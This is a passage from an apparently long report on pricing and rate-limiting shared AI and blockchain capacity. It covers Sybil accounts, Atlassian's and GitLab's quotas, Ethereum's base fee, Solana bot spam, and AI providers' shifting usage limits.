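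They checked this condition with a model fitted to two generations of Nvidia processors, the H100 and the faster B200, and it held in 83% of 105 configurations. Two tiers earned the seller 26–66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware cost was a significant share of a request's value. If requests were worth much more than the hardware cost, a single fast tier was enough. The best price per task did not depend on how many tasks a buyer had, which supports charging the same rate for large and small volumes.

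These gains are profit for the seller, not value for everyone. The profit-maximising menu excludes buyers whose willingness to pay is below a threshold. If willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is one-half, so half the buyers get nothing even when serving some of them would be worth the cost. The model also leaves out queues, so it can't show what happens when too many buyers choose the same tier.

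In *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026) model a queue in which the platform maximises total welfare by choosing how much effort the AI puts into each job and whose job goes first. More effort improves the work but makes everyone else wait longer.

With two types of customer, the best plan sometimes gives the patient ones short jobs and serves them first, especially when most customers are patient. No menu can achieve this, because if a shorter wait is worth its price to a patient customer, it's worth even more to an impatient one, who would choose it too. When the value of a job rises in proportion to effort, the best menu still achieves at least 75% of the welfare that a platform could reach if it knew every customer's type.

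That guarantee doesn't cover other relationships between effort and value. In a case study based on published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, the menu lost up to 53.4% of the achievable welfare when there were two customer types. With a continuous range of types, the best plan always gives more impatient customers shorter waits, and a menu with enough options can fully achieve it.

A menu sorts agents reliably only if the platform doesn't later use their choices against them. If it raised prices for agents who had shown their impatience by choosing the fast tier, some would start choosing the slow one.

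## What if one owner runs many agents or accounts?

In the models so far, each user has one identity, but a company can run a thousand copies of an agent and perhaps register many of them under separate accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one owner uses many identities to get more than its share. Whether an owner gains by splitting its agents across accounts depends on the platform's rule.

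### Equal shares per account

Suppose a platform divides its capacity equally among accounts. If n − 1 owners have one account each and another owner has m, that owner gets m/(n − 1 + m) of the capacity. With nine other owners, an owner with one account gets 10%, one with two gets 18% and one with ten gets 53%.

If every owner runs many accounts, none of them gains. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives the equilibrium for n identical owners who compete for shares of a prize worth R. Each spends (n − 1)R/n², so ten owners together spend 90% of the prize, and each gets the same tenth it would have had anyway.

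Fair queueing loses its advantage too. In the earlier example, if B spreads its 0.6 jobs a second evenly over six accounts, all seven accounts send jobs at the same rate. A's average time in the system then rises from 1.25 to 3.3 seconds, the same as when the server handles jobs in order of arrival.

### Collusion and invented users

Park and van der Schaar consider a single transmitter that controls several users on the radio channel. They call a target coalition-proof if no group of users can change its sending probabilities so that at least one member gains and none loses.

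Under the collective rule, a target is safe against a pair of users exactly when their two sending probabilities add up to at most 1. Above that, they interfere with each other so often that both gain if they both send less. For example, if the targets are 0.3 and 0.8, cutting back to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the first user's payoff from 0.06 to 0.0625 and the second's from 0.56 to 0.5625. These figures leave out packet values and the other users' traffic. Everyone else gains as well, so the original target was not Pareto efficient.

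More generally, a target is safe against every coalition exactly when it is Pareto efficient. A group can't gain by sending more, because the manager responds to the sum of its members' overuse. If two users each exceed their targets by 10%, the manager jams 20% of slots, and each gets at most 1.1 × 0.8 = 88% of its former payoff. Park and van der Schaar prove that any change by a coalition that helps some members and hurts none also doesn't hurt outsiders. Such a change is therefore possible only if the target was inefficient. The equal target of 1/n is efficient, so it is safe against every coalition.

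However, the definition ignores deviations that hurt even one member, while an owner cares only about its accounts' total. Suppose four users have targets of 0.25 and one owner controls two of them. When everyone sends at their target, the owner's two accounts together get 0.211. If one of its accounts stays silent and the other sends at 0.5, the manager still doesn't jam, because total use relative to the targets hasn't changed. The owner's total rises to 0.281 because its accounts no longer collide with each other, and each of the other two users falls from 0.105 to 0.094. A throttle that punishes each account separately would prevent this.

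Neither kind of throttle prevents an owner from inventing users, because the proofs assume a fixed set of users. If one of four owners registers three extra accounts, the manager counts seven users and lowers the target to 1/7. All seven accounts comply, so none are punished. The owner's total throughput rises from 0.105 to 0.227, while each other owner's falls to 0.057.

### Which prices reward splitting

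Under each of these price lists, a single account pays $4 for 200 units of use.

| Price list | One account uses 200 units | Two accounts use 100 units each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents a unit | $4 | $4 |
| 1 cent a unit up to 100, then 3 cents | $4 | $2 |
| 3 cents a unit up to 100, then 1 cent | $4 | $6 |

With a constant price per unit, an owner pays the same total however many accounts they use. A price that rises with an account's use encourages owners to split their use across accounts, while a volume discount encourages them to merge accounts, for example by buying through a reseller. To prevent splitting, buying in parts under several names must never cost less than buying the whole under one. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) proves a general version of this condition.

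Weitzman recommends a schedule in which the price rises as use exceeds a quota. If the platform applies it to each account, an owner can keep paying the low price by opening more accounts. A free allowance has the same flaw, because its price starts at zero and then rises. A price that rises with the total load avoids this flaw, because every account pays the same price at any given moment. Kelly's bidding rule also avoids it, because two bids of 1 buy the same share as one bid of 2.

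The choice between a throttle and a price therefore depends on what the platform can find out. To set an equal-share throttle, it has to know which accounts have the same owner, while a constant price per unit requires information about demand. If accounts are cheap to open and hard to link, a common price divides capacity better, and a cap on total requests in progress can still prevent collapse.

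### Trial accounts at GitLab

A price per unit deters only owners who pay it. Customers of GitLab, which hosts software projects, share a quota for Anthropic's Claude models. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, one internet address using automated trial accounts sent more than 68% of the requests to one of GitLab's access points for agents, which exhausted the quota for the Opus and Sonnet models.

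Other customers frequently got rate-limit errors when they used Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, although they could switch to another model. GitLab blocked the address and error rates fell, but some elevated traffic continued from other addresses. When it wrote the report, GitLab had asked Anthropic for a larger quota and was still working on a permanent fix for trial-account abuse. It also planned to monitor total use across its two AI services, which it had been tracking separately.

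Anthropic's limit on GitLab protected Anthropic's capacity, but it left GitLab's customers to compete for the remaining quota. A larger quota would delay the next shortage without giving anyone a reason to use less.

### Atlassian's pooled limits

A dispute at Atlassian shows how a limit can create a new shared resource. Atlassian runs Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents, and other firms sell apps that connect to them. In March 2026 it began to phase in limits based on points. According to Atlassian's developer guide, *Rate limiting*, each request uses one point, plus one or two for every object it reads. Fetching one work item uses 2 points, and fetching a group of eight users uses 17.

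Atlassian gives each app 65,000 points an hour by default, which all of the app's customers share. Atlassian calls this the Global Pool, but each app has its own. After a review, apps with very heavy use can move to a second tier where each customer has a separate quota.

App makers objected to Atlassian's limits in *2026 point-based rate limits*, a thread on its developer forum. If a customer moves 65,000 work items and an app responds to each with one request, that customer alone can use up the app's points for the hour. The app could then stop working for its other customers until the hour ends. Several app makers also warned that someone could do this deliberately. They proposed separate limits for each customer, shorter time windows, or slowing requests down instead of refusing them.

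Atlassian replied that about 95% of apps had not exceeded the pool in the past year's traffic, and that it would restrict an app only for sustained overuse. It postponed the start by a month and exempted customers who were moving their data to its cloud service. It declined to publish its exact thresholds, so app makers could not check how much overuse it would tolerate.

The critics had a sound economic point, because the pool creates a congestion externality in which one customer's heavy use of an app can crowd out the app's other customers. Atlassian's limit protects its servers from each app, but the app maker now has to prevent this crowding. The default pool therefore suits apps that rarely come near the limit.

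Points can also count against the wrong account. When one app exports Confluence pages, it can trigger other apps whose content appears on them, and the requests those apps make count against their own quotas. One app maker estimated that a single search could use about 7.5% of another app's hourly points. Atlassian agreed the problem needed investigation but said its safeguards allowed for short spikes.

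It is unclear whether the lockouts that app makers feared have happened. In April 2026, some apps had trouble with refused requests for more than a day, and Atlassian raised certain limits in response. But Atlassian's *Some Forge apps experiencing increased Jira API rate limiting errors (429)* (2026) describes a different limit and does not mention the points pool.

Each app has its own pool, so a developer could get more points by giving every customer a separate copy. Atlassian's *Evolving API rate limits* rules this out by grouping copies and making them share one quota. The second tier creates a milder incentive to split, because its quota stops growing at 500,000 points an hour. An Enterprise customer with 10,000 users gets 45 points per user an hour, but one with 100,000 users gets 5.

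### What the remedies cost

If the platform verifies who owns each account, it can apply its throttle to each owner instead of each account. This reduces owners' privacy, because the platform has to collect identity records and link them to what each owner's agents do. Verification also excludes people who lack the right documents or need to stay anonymous.

Setting a limit for each paying organisation requires less personal information, and Anthropic already does this. It works as long as setting up another organisation costs more than the extra quota is worth. But it puts all of a reseller's customers under one limit, as happens at GitLab, and it excludes anyone who can't pay.

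The platform can instead make each account costly to open. If nine other owners have one account each, opening a second account raises an owner's share from 10% to 18.2%. If the whole capacity is worth $1,000 a year to that owner, a second account must cost at least $82 a year to deter the owner from opening it. A refundable deposit costs the owner only the lost interest, so at 5% interest the deposit would have to be about $1,640. Small users may not be able to afford that, and the right amount again depends on what the service is worth to its users.

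Some requirements cost large owners less per account than small owners. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that one owner can reuse, such as a verified phone number. If a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c, someone with one account pays K + c. An owner who puts m accounts on each number pays K/m + c per account.

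In an example with prices from 2013–14, a user with one account pays 14.6 cents, while an owner of 60 accounts pays 9 cents per account. If the platform raises the price of the option the small user buys by one cent, that user pays a cent more and the large owner pays no more than before. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the large owner's advantage. But the platform must then record which accounts share a number, and some of the burden falls on people who legitimately need several accounts.

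Auction theorists try to remove the incentive to split one owner's bids across several names, without identifying anyone. An auction is false-name-proof if no bidder gains by using several names. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) points out that an auction may fail this test even when honest bidding is the best strategy.

Suppose A and B each need the same two processors. The pair is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and the platform charges winners for the harm they do to others. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 6. If B pretends to be two bidders who each offer 10 for one processor, both win. Each pays nothing, because the other bidders' winning bids total 10 whether or not it takes part. B gets the processors for free, although they are worth more to A.

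Removing the incentive to open extra accounts can waste capacity. Suppose accounts are free and each of N accounts gets the same share, s(N). A second account brings no gain only if 2 × s(N + 1) is at most s(N), so every new account must at least halve everyone's share. *The Cost of Sybils* describes a rule that just meets this condition. Under it, an owner with k accounts expects to get k/2^(y + k − 1) of the resource when others hold y accounts. Four honest users with one account each would together get half of the resource, and ten would get about 2%, leaving the rest unused.

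Buyers face a similar problem when they hire a team of suppliers, such as the owners of links along a network route. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) proves that, in the worst case, any false-name-proof auction makes the buyer overpay by a factor that grows roughly as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of items on offer.

A constant price per unit is also false-name-proof and does not have to leave capacity idle, but users who can't afford it get nothing.

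## What happened when blockchains priced or throttled trading bots?

For years, blockchains have charged self-interested software for shared capacity under published rules that apply automatically. A blockchain is a shared record of payments and trades that many computers maintain by adding blocks of transactions, and each block has limited space. Trading bots compete for that space because a profitable opportunity, such as a token that is cheaper on one exchange than another, goes to the first transaction to reach it.

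Most of these bots are simple programs. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in 2025, describes a typical one, which sends a transaction that checks prices on dozens of exchanges, trades if it finds a profit, and otherwise stops. Such bots can show how profit-seeking owners adapt their software to a price or a throttle, but not whether a language model would send fewer requests after reading about a fee in its prompt. A bot also pays for each attempt immediately, while an agent's owner may not see the bill for weeks.

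### Ethereum's base fee

Until August 2021, people and bots on Ethereum bid for space in blocks and paid their full bid, so they had to guess what others would offer. Fees swung widely. *EIP 1559* (Buterin, Conner and colleagues, 2019) notes that the price had once reached a hundred times its usual minimum, although adding one more transaction to a block took no more work than before. Ethereum adopted a version of the proposal on 5 August 2021.

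Every transaction now pays a base fee for each unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. After each block, the network calculates the fee for the next one:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target)/target).

At launch, the target was 15 million gas per block and the maximum was 30 million (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*). The fee therefore rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. The table shows the fee over three blocks, in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency).

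| Block | Base fee | Gas used | Change | Next base fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 million | +12.5% | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 21 million | +5% | 47.25 |
| 3 | 47.25 | 9 million | −5% | 44.89 |

This is a load-driven price like the one described earlier, with g = 1/8. It needs no data on what transactions are worth because it responds only to the size of each block. This works only if the maximum is larger than the target. If both were 15 million, blocks would be full at the right price and also at a price that was far too low, and the formula would respond the same way to both.

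Senders state the most they will pay per unit of gas and a tip for the miner, who assembled the block in 2021. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) analyses when it is best to bid honestly. Suppose the base fee is 40, including a transaction costs the miner 2, and the transaction is worth 60 to its sender. An honest sender states a maximum of 60 and a tip of 2, and pays 42. A larger tip would only increase the payment, and a maximum below 42 would keep the transaction out. If the transaction were worth 41, the sender would do best to wait.

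Roughgarden proves that honest bidding is a dominant strategy if the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee plus the miner's cost, and nobody bids more than a transaction is worth to them. The result also covers a user who sends many transactions, if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, so that user gains nothing by splitting them between accounts. But when demand jumps and the block can't hold everyone, senders have to outbid each other with tips, and the best tip again depends on what others offer.

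Ethereum destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the miner. If miners kept it, they could privately refund part of it to senders unwilling to pay the full price, and the published price would no longer be binding.

### Waiting times and volatility

Liu and colleagues compared about two weeks before the change with two weeks in late August 2021. The median waiting time in a typical block fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds. Fees changed little at first, which is unsurprising because the target stayed at the old block size and the new rule mainly changed how users competed for block space. Most users seemed to bid roughly honestly, setting maximums well above the price they paid and offering small tips.

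The price alone may not explain the fall in waiting times. The maximum block size doubled on the same day, so a burst of transactions that would once have waited could fit into the next block. Liu and colleagues controlled for daily patterns and market volatility, but they could not separate the effect of the new way of bidding from that of the larger blocks.

Liu and colleagues measured one kind of volatility, the gap between high and low prices within a block relative to the median. It rose from 0.26 to 0.34 just after the change but shrank as more users adopted the new kind of bid, and they predicted that it would reach 0.10 if everyone did. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) cites later studies that found steadier prices. In its own model, however, usage on connected chains can swing between extremes at a step size that would be stable on a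 single chain. An AI platform that priced several linked services separately might have the same problem.

Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) found in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* that blocks were about half full on average, as intended, but often jumped between nearly empty and completely full even when demand was stable. During one such period the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, so small changes in the price shifted a lot of demand.

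The base fee also rose too slowly to handle sudden surges. On 14 August 2021, a rush for newly issued digital collectibles raised the average price paid from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee can rise by at most 27% in two blocks, so nearly all the rationing happened through tips. The base fee would need 30 full blocks in a row, or about six and a half minutes at the time, to rise from 40 to 1,360 gwei. In the meantime, the cap on block size protected the network. Reijsbergen and colleagues propose a step size that grows during surges and shrinks in calm periods, which worked better than the fixed step in their simulations.

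### Minting bots and the Solana outage

Solana, a blockchain built for speed and low fees, stopped producing blocks for seven hours on 30 April and 1 May 2022. The cause was a sale of NFTs, unique digital tokens that people collect and trade, through a program called Candy Machine. According to the Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022), the price was fixed and each NFT went to the first buyer to ask, so bots sent as many requests as they could.

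Solana received 6 million transactions per second, and traffic at individual machines exceeded 100 gigabits per second. Its average load was about 2,700 transactions per second, according to CoinDesk's *Here’s Why Solana Ceased Block Production for 7 Hours on Saturday* (2022). Solana's validators are computers that vote on which blocks to accept. Too few votes got through the traffic, so unfinished versions of the record piled up, and validators ran out of memory and crashed.

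Failed attempts cost the bots almost nothing. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives Solana's base fee as 5,000 lamports per signature, or 0.000005 SOL, the network's currency. A bot that values an NFT at 1 SOL can make 200,000 attempts before the fees exceed that value. Bots pay nothing for attempts that the network drops before processing.

That night Metaplex, the organisation behind Candy Machine, announced a "botting penalty" of 0.01 SOL (CoinDesk, 2022) for invalid requests, such as trying to buy before the sale opened or after everything had sold. The penalty was 2,000 times the base fee, so the same bot could afford only 100 penalised attempts.

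Bots lost over 426 SOL in the first few days and the spam stopped, according to *A Complete History of Solana Outages* by Helius, a company that provides services to Solana developers. That is about 42,600 penalties, fewer than the number of transactions that arrived in a hundredth of a second at the peak. The small total fits Helius's account, because an effective deterrent would collect few penalties. But Helius gives no traffic figures for before and after, and bots may also have had fewer popular sales to chase.

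The penalty's design is useful whatever its exact effect, because it targeted requests that honest buyers seldom make rather than all heavy use. An AI platform could similarly charge for retries that arrive before the waiting time in its refusal message has passed.

### Why the price may not have stopped the outages

Solana's developers then made three broader changes:

- They rebuilt the way transactions reach validators on QUIC, a protocol that lets a machine limit the traffic it accepts from each source.
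- They allotted traffic by stake, the amount of SOL that backs a validator. A validator with 0.5% of the stake may send at least 0.5% of the traffic to whichever machine is producing the next block. An owner gains nothing by splitting a stake between several identities.
- They introduced priority fees, which let senders pay more to have their transactions processed earlier. Solana can process unrelated transactions in parallel, so the fee is meant to rise only for those that compete for the same item, such as a popular NFT sale.

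Helius counts seven outages in Solana's first five years and blames spam for two of them, in September 2021 and April 2022. It attributes all later outages to software bugs.

The priority fee probably did little to reduce outages. A sender pays it only when the network processes the transaction, but the 2022 flood overwhelmed validators before that point. Limits on each source and shares based on stake act earlier, when traffic arrives. The developers also reduced memory use, and all these changes came within a fairly short time, so we can't tell from the record of outages how much each one helped.

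Priority fees also did not end wasteful attempts. Zheng and colleagues examined 2.9 billion transactions from August 2023 to July 2024, excluding validators' votes, and found that 1.51 billion of them, or 52%, had failed. The network kept running despite these failures. Bots' transactions failed 58% of the time. Two kinds of error caused two-thirds of the failures, and the most common reason for bots was that the price or profit they wanted was no longer available.

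Ethereum's failure rate was 1% to 3% in earlier studies that Zheng and colleagues cite. Higher fees only partly explain this rate. Ethereum bots can also usually see pending transactions and bid for a place in private auctions, which filter out most losing attempts before they reach a block.

### Speculative transactions on low-fee networks

Several networks built on Ethereum process transactions separately and then post compressed records to the main chain. Their fees are often around a cent. They keep pending transactions private, so a bot can't see an opportunity until the block is published, and by then a rival may have taken it. Bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether an opportunity exists, and each transaction checks for a profitable trade when it runs. Researchers call these transactions spam when they repeatedly check prices and rarely trade.

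On several of these networks, Flashbots found that spam used more than half of the gas but paid less than a tenth of the fees. On OP Mainnet, spam used about 57% of the gas and paid about 9% of the fees. On Base, over a million blocks in February 2025, it used 56% of the gas and paid 14% of the fees, slightly more than a tenth. One bot made about 350 failed attempts for every success. Together, the failed and successful attempts used 132 million gas, although a simple trade of this kind needs only about 200,000.

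Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its throughput from 15 million to 26 million gas per second. Non-spam use stayed at roughly 12 million, so spam took up almost all the added capacity. After February, non-spam use began to grow along with the total.

Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* reports a lower average, about a quarter of the gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. The figures differ because Flashbots measured near the peak and classified single transactions, while the later study classified whole programs month by month.

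### Why extra capacity attracts more attempts

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), the full version of that study, explains the growth with a short model. Suppose a block contains an opportunity worth r, and bots send S attempts that land in random order. The opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of the S + 1 positions before, between or after the attempts. Some bot captures it unless it comes after the last attempt, so the chance of capture is S/(S + 1), and each attempt earns r/(S + 1) on average.

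Bots keep adding attempts until the average gain equals the cost of an attempt, c:

S = r/c − 1.

If an opportunity is worth $1 and each attempt to capture it costs 10 cents, bots send 9 attempts. If the cost falls to 1 cent, they send 99. They spend 90 cents in the first case and 99 cents in the second, which is nearly the opportunity's whole value.

When block space is scarce, adding capacity lowers the price of space, which makes more attempts worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, if a block holds 800 units, ordinary users get 84% of the next small increase and bots get 16%. At 1,330 units, users get 29%. Beyond that point, the price is at its minimum and any added capacity goes unused. Without a minimum, the price would approach zero and the number of attempts would keep rising.

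In this model, if the number of ordinary users grows and the network adds capacity to match, spam's share levels off before bots take all the capacity. Competition may also be weaker in practice than in the model, since Flashbots traced more than 80% of the spam on Base to two operators.

The data fit the main prediction. From a major upgrade in March 2024 to a peak in June 2025, spam on Base grew 184-fold and other use 11-fold. Across 912 days, a 1% higher capacity target was associated with 1.64% more spam. This is a correlation, and Base may have raised capacity when trading was already increasing. When Base cut its target from 70 million to 50 million gas in June 2025, spam fell by 34% over the next month, but other use also fell by 24%, which makes cutting capacity an inefficient way to get rid of bots.

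AI agents could face the same incentive wherever they check repeatedly for something scarce, such as a cancelled booking. If the platform adds capacity and each check becomes cheaper, the agents' owners can afford to check more often.

### A minimum price

Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times. The table shows Wang and colleagues' comparison of daily averages before and after each change.

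| New minimum (gwei) | Start | Change in spam | Change in other use | Spam's share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 5 December | −40% | +9% | 26.9% → 16.8% |
| 0.0005 | 18 December | −55% | +19% | 22.5% → 9.8% |
| 0.001 | 23 January | +104% | −6% | 5.7% → 11.6% |
| 0.002 | 3 February | +48% | −6% | 9.7% → 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 20 February | −20% | −3% | 11.8% → 9.9% |

Spam's share then stayed mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. Overall, the minimum price seems to have discouraged bots without driving many other users away. But spam rose after two of the five steps, and Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile markets created more opportunities for bots at the time. A fixed minimum has this weakness because bots weigh the cost of an attempt against the possible gain, which changes.

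Arbitrum doubled its minimum price on 9 January 2026. Under the model, spam should have fallen by about half if that minimum set the cost of an attempt and nothing else changed. Over the next 90 days, spam fell by 23% and other use fell by 16%, so much of the decline in spam may have been unrelated to the price. Three programs, two of them apparently from one operator, produced 45% of Arbitrum's spam in February, so one operator's decision could distort the before-and-after comparison.

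When bots bid for position, a surge in demand can lead to higher bids instead of more attempts. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) examined bots on Base, where a higher fee can buy an earlier place. During an October market shock, the fees these bots paid rose to 4.7 standard deviations above the month's average, while the number of transactions and the failure rate barely moved. But the failure rate was already near its ceiling before the shock, so the auction had not removed the existing waste.

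Flashbots proposes to let bots inspect pending transactions inside secure hardware and then bid for the place they want in the transaction order. Bots would no longer need to send a transaction just to find out whether an opportunity exists.

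## Will the platform keep to its rule, and in whose interest will it set it?

Park and van der Schaar's manager applies its rule whatever happens and gains nothing from the channel, whereas an AI platform can switch its rule off and has its revenue and rivals to consider.

### The temptation to relent

Suppose a platform announces that it will suspend any agent that floods the service. A suspension costs the platform some of that customer's fees.

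| What happens | Agent's payoff | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds back | 3 | 4 |
| The agent floods and the platform suspends it | 1 | 1 |
| The agent floods and the platform relents | 5 | 2 |

An agent holds back if it believes the threat. But once an agent has flooded, the platform gets 2 by relenting and only 1 by carrying out the threat. An agent that realizes this will flood and get 5, leaving the platform with 2 instead of 4.

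Enforcement doesn't have to be certain to deter flooding. If the platform enforces its rule with probability q, flooding gives the agent an average payoff of 5 − 4q, so the agent holds back when q is above one-half.

Concern for its reputation can give the platform a reason to enforce its rule. Suppose that once it fails to suspend an agent that breaks the rule, every later agent floods. Suspending the agent then lowers the platform's payoff by 1 now but raises it by 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if the platform values the next round at more than a third of the present one. If suspending a large customer would lower the payoff by 10, the platform must value the next round at more than 83% of the present one. The platform is therefore most likely to let off large customers, especially if it can do so privately and keep its reputation.

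Some rules are easier for a platform to keep than others. A cap on requests in progress is credible when it matters most, because the platform gains nothing by admitting one more request to a full server. Charging a fee brings in money but may drive the customer away. A suspension that outlasts the overload is the hardest to keep, because once the overload ends, enforcing it protects only the platform's reputation.

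### When agents see the rule imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a leader that cannot back out may lose its advantage if followers see its choice imperfectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this argument with a game that also fits a platform choosing between strict and lax enforcement. The platform's payoff is listed first.

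| | Agent holds back | Agent overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform is strict** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Platform is lax** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

For any given action by the agent, strict enforcement lowers the platform's payoff, so the platform would rather be lax. The agent prefers to hold back under strict enforcement and to overuse the resource under lax enforcement. If the agent sees the platform's choice perfectly, the platform does best to be strict and gets 4.80, but if the agent sees nothing, the platform is lax and gets 3.20.

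Now suppose the agent misreads the platform's choice one time in a hundred. An agent that is certain the platform is strict will dismiss any sign of laxity as a misreading and hold back anyway. The platform could then relax and get 6.40, so the agent's certainty was unjustified. In the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, the platform is lax and the agent overuses the resource, however small the chance of error.

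Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. This game has an equilibrium in which the platform is strict 99% of the time. The agent holds back when it sees strictness and overuses about half the time when it sees laxity. A sign of laxity is equally likely to be a real lapse or a misreading, so the agent is indifferent between holding back and overusing. The risk of overuse is just enough to keep the platform from preferring laxity.

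The platform's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 4.78, so it keeps almost all of the gain from moving first. With a 10% chance of error, its payoff is 4.60, and it still keeps seven-eighths of that gain.

Huck and Müller's experiment supports the reply. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders made the strict choice in the fifth and final round. With 10% noise, 9 of 11 did so in each of the last three rounds of a ten-round session. Followers mostly trusted the signal. After a sign of strictness, they made the choice corresponding to overuse in only 16 of 212 cases. However, the players were people, not AI agents, and there were too few signs of laxity to test the predicted randomising closely.

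A small cost of observing the leader's choice can undermine commitment as much as noise can. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that, in many standard games, this cost leaves the leader no better off than if followers could not see its choice at all. A follower that is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep to its commitment. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, models contests in which followers can buy a more or less precise signal, and finds a randomised equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

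A platform should therefore make its rule easy for software to read and return a distinct error when it applies a penalty. Otherwise an agent can't easily tell enforcement from a fault.

### Automatic enforcement and discretion

On 25 March 2025, a faulty machine at OpenAI set off the company's rate limiter. Customers received unexpected 429 errors, and the global error rate reached as much as 20% during an incident that lasted nearly three hours. OpenAI temporarily disabled rate limits for all customers. It then repaired the machine, changed the limiter so that it would keep working when a machine failed, and turned the limits back on. (OpenAI's account omits the year, but Pingoru's *OpenAI* (2025), a status log, records a customer's problems with OpenAI errors on that date.)

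The limits themselves were causing the refusals, so turning them off was not a failure of resolve. OpenAI does not say whether customers sent more requests while the limits were off, so the incident doesn't show how much the limits normally restrain customers. It does show that an operator can turn off automatic enforcement when it wants to, whereas a blockchain's software applies its fee rule to everyone.

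Automatic systems can also block the wrong customers. A month earlier, a faulty script had switched some OpenAI accounts from paying after use to paying in advance, and the system rejected their requests as over quota. According to OpenAI (2025), confusion over several simultaneous account migrations delayed the fix.

Discretion lets a platform correct such errors, but it also gives customers a reason to ask for exceptions. The platform can limit these requests by announcing in advance when it will suspend a rule, for example only when the limiter malfunctions. In the suspension example, the rule still deters owners as long as the platform is more likely than not to enforce it. Rare, unpredictable suspensions do little harm, but an owner who can count on an exception is no longer deterred.

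### Limits that keep changing

AI providers have often changed their usage limits. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, to begin a month later. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted by Willison (2025)). In an email to subscribers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, the company blamed people who ran Claude around the clock for "impacting system capacity for all", which is a congestion externality.

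In 2026 most of the changes went the other way:

- For two weeks in March, Anthropic doubled its five-hour limits outside weekday peak hours (Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026)).
- In May, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying subscribers and ended a peak-hours reduction for individual plans. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increases to new computing capacity, including more than 220,000 processors from SpaceX.
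- From 13 May, it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives an extended end date of 19 August, and the company later extended the increase again.
- On 14 September, it replaced the temporary increase with a permanent one of 25%. If the standard limit was 100, customers went from 150 to 125, a cut of 17%, as Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that Reece (2026) quotes.

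paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, argues that after four months customers regarded the temporary level as normal, so Anthropic could no longer end the promotion without appearing to cut their limits. paddo also reports that Anthropic began metering its Fable 5 model in July and reversed the decision within two weeks. That looks more like a platform relenting, though it concerned what a subscription covers, not a penalty for flooding.

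A platform can change a limit without breaking its commitment. The right cap rises when the platform adds capacity, and owners can adapt if they learn of a change before it takes effect. Anthropic gave about a month's notice of the 2025 limits and 16 days' notice of the September cut.

Forgiving past use, by contrast, gives owners who expect it a reason to use their allowance early. Suppose two owners each have a weekly allowance of 100 units, and by Thursday one has used all of it and the other has used 40. If the platform then restores both allowances to 100, the first owner can use 200 units in total and the second only 140. Codex Resets, a site that tracks OpenAI's announcements, had counted 35 resets of the usage limits on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by July 2026. They came 8.9 days apart on average, often without warning.

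In June, OpenAI also began letting customers save a reset for later, according to *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends* (Siddiqui, 2026). Because customers decide when to use a saved reset, they no longer have a reason to hurry.

A platform can also change a limit by changing how it measures use. In November 2026 OpenAI told customers that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, notes that customers would reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that OpenAI's email contained no figures. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that from December one allowance measured in tokens covers both products on several paid plans.

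A platform that learns from its customers has to revise its rule, and owners then respond to both the current rule and the one they expect next. If owners believed that Anthropic would always set its limit so that only 5% of subscribers reached it, heavy users as a group could raise the next limit by using more now. The platform can commit to a fixed formula for revising its limits and let the limits vary, as Ethereum does with its base fee. Occasional promotions and resets don't follow such a formula.

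### One seller or two

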